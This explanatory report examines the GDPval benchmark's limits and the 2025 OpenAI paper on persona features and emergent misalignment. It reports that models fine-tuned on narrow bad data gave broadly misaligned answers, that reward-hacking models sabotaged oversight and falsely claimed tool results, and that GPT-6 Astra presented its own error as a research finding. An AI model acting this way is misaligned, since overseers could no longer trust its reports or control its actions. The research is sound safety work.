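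The standard for accepting a model's work matters even more. The formula treats every output that doesn't beat the expert's as useless. The researchers asked other experts to rate a set of GPT-5's losing outputs. The most common rating was acceptable but worse than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the experts preferred the model's work after all.

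GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so these ratings suggest that no more than about 18% of all its outputs were unusable. A professional who accepted anything usable would need about 4.5 + 109 + 0.18 × 404 = 186 minutes, less than half the usual time. This calculation is rough, but whether GPT-5 cut a professional's time by 11% or by more than half depends largely on how good the work had to be.

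Catastrophic outputs include giving a wrong diagnosis and recommending fraud. They made up about 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losses, or nearly 2% of all its work if every comparison it didn't win counts as a loss. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes, and in medicine or law one mistake could easily outweigh the time saved on many tasks.

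### What the score leaves out

GDPval tasks come with nearly everything needed to do them, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is first. Graders rated 89% of the prompts as well specified. The model responds only once, so it cannot ask a client questions or submit a second draft.

The researchers tested how much detailed prompts matter in GDPval by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts no longer explained where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its scores can't be compared directly with the headline results. Still, the drop suggests that GDPval overstates how well models would handle a vague request from a manager.

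GDPval also excludes physical work and tasks that require private data, specialised company software, talking to people or extensive unwritten knowledge, so its nursing tasks are mostly paperwork. Five tasks per occupation is a small sample even for the digital parts of these jobs.

Each occupation supplies five tasks to GDPval's gold subset, and the headline score doesn't weight them by their contribution to GDP, so a concierge's work counts as much as a lawyer's. SWE-Lancer, in contrast, weights its tasks by price. The GDPval researchers estimated a dollar value for each task, so they could also have reported a weighted score.

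### Beyond the human baseline

In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* that GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval and that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably surpassed them. In the GDPval team's updated results, the best model had a win rate of roughly 74%, counting ties. Scores from different sources may not be comparable, because the public leaderboard reports win rates both with and without ties, and Epoch AI shows the rate without ties by default.

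Ho thought GDPval had a familiar problem, because models had beaten its human baseline while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That doesn't by itself prove the benchmark wrong, since companies may need time to change how they work, and Patwardhan and colleagues had expected adoption to lag behind capability. Alternatively, models may do well on GDPval but still be unable to do the jobs it represents. Tests on less tidy work can help distinguish between these explanations.

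One such test is the Remote Labor Index, which uses complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a professional's, which is also the standard in GDPval when ties are included. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is still far below scores on GDPval, probably because the index's projects are larger and many require specialised design tools.

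In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

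In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count a 65% score as a failure because a person must still find and fix the remaining errors, which may be in the hardest parts of the task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A reviewer who read only the finished report could easily have missed the mistake.

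Epoch repeated the test with six newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

Epoch's results support the view that GDPval leaves out some of the harder parts of professional work, but the evidence is limited to 11 tasks from one research group, which can't represent a whole economy. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task, which it now partly automates, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps Epoch's benchmark useful for tracking progress, but makes its average score a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

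### Which work should a benchmark cover?

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis also call it a mistake to choose tasks by share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields where the most capable models are worth their high price. Their benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 such fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and AI research, and omits government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis made its 206 tasks with 14 specialist partners.

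When GDPx came out in early November, the best model scored 12%. That score is a poor guide to how much of the work in these fields AI can do, because the partners were looking for tasks that current models usually fail. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking models from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by late November.

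SemiAnalysis is right that GDPval is a poor way to compare the best models if most of them already beat the human baseline. But a benchmark of the most profitable uses can't show whether AI is becoming able to do the work of a social worker or a property manager. Starting from the occupations that earn the most is sensible for a question about the whole labour market.

Kan and colleagues also call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models because its tasks date from before agents were common. They exaggerate slightly, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent two months earlier. But GDPval's self-contained tasks don't test whether an agent can manage a long project. Even so, they found that it was the most popular general benchmark in announcements of new models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6.

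### Does the score predict use?

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), by Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar, examines whether gains on GDPval go along with greater use of OpenAI's models by ChatGPT's business customers. It compares how much GPT-5.6 improved on GDPval tasks for each type of department with how fast that department's use of the most capable models grew. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

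A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth (0.34² ≈ 0.12). With only 19 departments, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with no relationship. Mokski and Sarkar suggest that benchmarks may help forecast usage but don't capture everything that affects it. Usage is also an imperfect measure of economic value, since people may send more requests to a model without getting more work done.

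### Patwardhan and Chatterji on AI and work

When GDPval came out, Patwardhan told Axios that OpenAI could finally measure its models' performance in the real world as well as on academic tests, and called this "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GDPval provides evidence about economically valuable work but very little about autonomy, because a person has already chosen each task, gathered the files and written the instructions.

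Ronnie Chatterji, then OpenAI's chief economist, was more cautious about what the results meant for employment. He told Axios that people's tasks at work might change, and that "It's gonna be hard to track the direct impact on the job market." He expected the economic value to come from AI complementing workers.

GDPval can't test that prediction because it compares a model's work with a person's and doesn't measure what the two produce together. The savings formula comes closest, but it only estimates savings for an imagined workflow. In the later version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warn that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and say that employers shouldn't use the results to justify decisions about hiring, firing or pay.

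## The 2025 paper on persona features and emergent misalignment

In June 2025, OpenAI published *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al.). While Patwardhan's benchmarks test what models can do, this paper is about how training on bad examples in one narrow area can change the way they tend to behave. It traces much of the change in GPT-4o to persona features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to types of character.

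Patwardhan had a supporting role in the paper, listed tenth of eleven authors and not among the six core contributors. According to the paper, Patwardhan led OpenAI's Frontier Evals team and gave the project guidance. Wang and colleagues published the paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

### From insecure code to harmful answers

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In early 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that the model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of the misaligned answers said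 that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was learning from the apparent intent behind the answers as well as from the code.

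Wang and colleagues used 44 of the Betley group's questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and the misalignment score is the percentage of answers graded 4 or 5. Wanting power didn't count as misaligned if the question invited it and the answer proposed nothing harmful. When an answer was garbled, off topic, absurd or a refusal, the researchers drew another one, so the score covers only usable answers. They also read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

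### Where the effect appears

The OpenAI team had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, whereas training it on correct answers never did. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

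Models trained on subtly wrong health advice had a misalignment score of 61.5%, against 17.7% for those trained on insecure code. Wang and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to how they generated the data. Models trained on code also tend to reply with code, which the grader doesn't treat as misaligned.

Safety training made little difference to these results. A "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

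The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a reward for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for insecure code or inaccurate advice. It also became misaligned, and a version trained without safety data became more so, although in one run on health advice the model never learned to earn the reward. A reward is a single number, so it conveys less than examples written by a misbehaving model, whose details might pass on that model's character. Wang and colleagues concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. Some of the retrained models referred in their written reasoning to playing another character, such as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

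The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment depends on the field. In datasets of 6,000 examples, the misalignment score reached 5.8% when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only 0.7% when three quarters of the code examples were insecure.

Training on human-written answers, by contrast, made GPT-4o misaligned only when it also made the model incoherent, and good answers did almost as much damage as bad ones. Among models that stayed coherent, misalignment was below 1%. The clearest results therefore come from artificial data, and an ordinary dataset with some errors may be less dangerous than the health experiment suggests.

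### How the team searched for a cause

For every token it processes, a model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits this activity into many features, of which few are active at once. Wang and colleagues trained one on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before any training for chat. It had 2.1 million features, with 64 active per token. It approximates the activations x as

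x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. Training minimizes the error |x − x̂|² while keeping nearly all the f values at zero.

As an invented example, take a model with only two numbers per token, and let b be zero. Feature 1 has the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has (0.6, 0.8). If x is (2.6, 0.9), activities of 2 and 1 give

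x̂ = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

which is off by 0.1 in the second number.

The researchers then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions, averaged each feature's activity over the tokens, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. If feature 2 in the example averaged 0.1 before fine-tuning and 0.9 afterwards, its change would be 0.8. They ranked the features by this change and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.

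Finally, they steered the model with each of these features by adding its direction to the activations at every token:

x′ = x + αd

The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α steers in the opposite direction. In the example, steering with feature 2 at α = 2 moves x from (2.6, 0.9) to (3.8, 2.5). After a first pass at one fixed strength, the team took the 40 features that caused the most misalignment and raised the strength of each until about 10% of answers were incoherent. They studied the ten most effective features in detail.

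Steering is necessary because a rise in a feature's activity doesn't prove that the feature causes anything. Fine-tuning changes many features at once, and some may rise only as a side effect. Steering changes one direction and leaves the model's weights alone, so any change in behaviour must come from that direction. The feature with the largest effect had the tenth-largest rise in activity, and none of the nine features with larger rises was among the final ten.

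Even so, showing that a direction can cause misalignment doesn't prove that fine-tuning causes it through that direction. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) acknowledges that steering can feel like a "blunt instrument", with some answers becoming incoherent or ending abruptly.

In a further experiment, steering the original GPT-4o with the strongest feature made every set of wrong advice easier for the model to predict, and almost every set of correct advice harder. Because training rewards better prediction, this result helps explain why fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens that feature.

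### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues named this feature the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0% to 57%. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well on the model trained on bad legal advice.

In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable people, such as Nazi war criminals and villains in fan fiction. In chats, it responds strongly to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and especially to those that tell the model to play a character without rules. The feature is more active on a random jailbreak of this kind than on a random harmless prompt about 96% of the time, compared with 93% for other kinds of jailbreak. This difference supports the view that the feature represents a character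 as well as harmful content.

Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. They matter because the toxic persona doesn't explain everything the fine-tuned models do. Steering GPT-4o with it led the model to recommend illegal acts but produced no factual errors on the team's test. Models trained on bad maths, science, health or car advice made errors in 61% to 92% of cases. No single feature reproduced the full behaviour of any fine-tuned model.

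The rise in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated misaligned from normal models in the main experiments. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers had used many of the same models to find the feature, and all the models were versions of GPT-4o trained on similar artificial data.

More interestingly, the feature may give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero, and models trained on larger shares of bad data did become misaligned. But Wang and colleagues didn't test how often a warning set at that level of activity would be a false alarm.

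They also looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is graded. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that cheated on tests. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment questions, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. In other tests, the cheating model sabotaged oversight in 45.7% of scenarios, compared with 22.9% for the honest one, and claimed results from tools it couldn't use in 17.8% of cases, compared with 6.6%. The feature's activity thus indicated a problem that the main questions missed, although steering with the feature didn't increase the false claims about tools.

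Other groups have seen broader misalignment after reward hacking. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites two such studies from 2025, one by MacDiarmid and others and one by Taylor and others. OpenAI's stricter grading and the training data may each account for some of the difference.

An early-warning system would also have to find problems nobody has described yet, but the original method starts from questions already known to reveal the misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature came 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person could check 100 features, but would still need a way to test which ones mattered.

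### Repairing the model

Further fine-tuning on good examples quickly reversed the misalignment. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, an unrelated field, reduced the score to 0.5% after 35 steps of four examples each.

The repair was less complete on a broader set of tests, where some bad behaviours hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed somewhat more active than in the original GPT-4o. The main repair experiment used the code model, which was much less misaligned than the models trained on bad advice.

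In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described another possible way to reverse emergent misalignment. The team looked at the features whose activity fell most during training on bad advice, and found one closely tied to GPT-4o's usual role as a helpful assistant. They reported that restoring this feature by steering brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with almost no incoherence. Many of the features that helped restore alignment caused little misalignment when subtracted. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing the assistant's character as well as gaining a toxic one.

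### Replications and rival explanations

Emergent misalignment is well established. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have reproduced it in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families, even when they trained only one very small add-on to the weights. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, so safety training can't be the sole cause.

Vetter and colleagues provide the closest independent check on OpenAI's account of the mechanism. They fine-tuned four openly available models on bad medical, legal and security advice and compared feature activity much as OpenAI had. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm and manipulation became more active, and those for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. In Gemma 3, steering with a single "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than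 fine-tuning had produced.

Vetter and colleagues tested whether steering a model strongly in any direction would make it misbehave. They steered three of the models with 50 features picked at random from those that had changed most. The average misalignment rate, at each feature's best strength, was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for features they had chosen for their meaning.

Vetter and colleagues also found that only about a fifth of the chosen features caused misalignment, and that a larger rise in activity didn't predict a larger effect. Subtracting the features that best caused misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't consistently remove it from fine-tuned models. They suggest that subtracting a feature works best when that feature is causing the particular model's misalignment. This is plausible and would fit the mixed results of subtracting the toxic persona from GPT-4o,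 but it means that researchers can't assume that one "evil" feature controls misalignment in every model.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that steering with sparse autoencoder features has had mixed results against simpler methods, and the features' names depend on someone's reading of the texts that activate them most. The best reply to critics of sparse autoencoders is that the main finding doesn't depend on this tool. Wang and colleagues describe 2025 work by Soligo and others, who subtracted a model's average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction also caused misalignment, and removing it reduced misalignment in several fine-tuned models. This is evidence for a general misalignment direction, though not for the label "persona".

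Another explanation is geometric and doesn't involve personas. Models represent more concepts than they have independent directions, so the directions overlap, and strengthening one feature can partly strengthen its neighbours. According to Vetter and colleagues, Minegishi and others (2026) found that training data is more likely to cause emergent misalignment if its features lie close to toxic ones. This could be part of the mechanism. But overlap alone doesn't easily explain why training on insecure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment when the user asks for such code, since the code is the same. The persona account explains this, because someone who writes insecure code on request needn't be malicious.

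*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) challenges the 2025 paper's account more directly. It argues that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart, instead of simply moving the assistant towards a bad one. The weakened assistant feature in GPT-4o is compatible with either account. A few dozen training steps or one added direction can bring the old character back, so the model can't have lost it altogether, which seems to favour a shift. The 2026 paper proposes a sharper test in which the model is fine-tuned on harmful data while being trained to keep its other characters' questionnaire answers unchanged. If the assistant still became misaligned, collapse couldn't be the whole cause.

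Two other studies support OpenAI's view that the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting persona directions before training any misaligned model, to avoid merely describing the effects of that training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules, but found no strong runs that learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

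If these characters come from the original training text, fine-tuning on more of that text might be expected to bring them out. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same material did. The persona account needs to explain this difference. Training on answers given in the assistant's place may teach the model to act as a villain, while stories only describe one. The model-written phrasing could also be responsible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.
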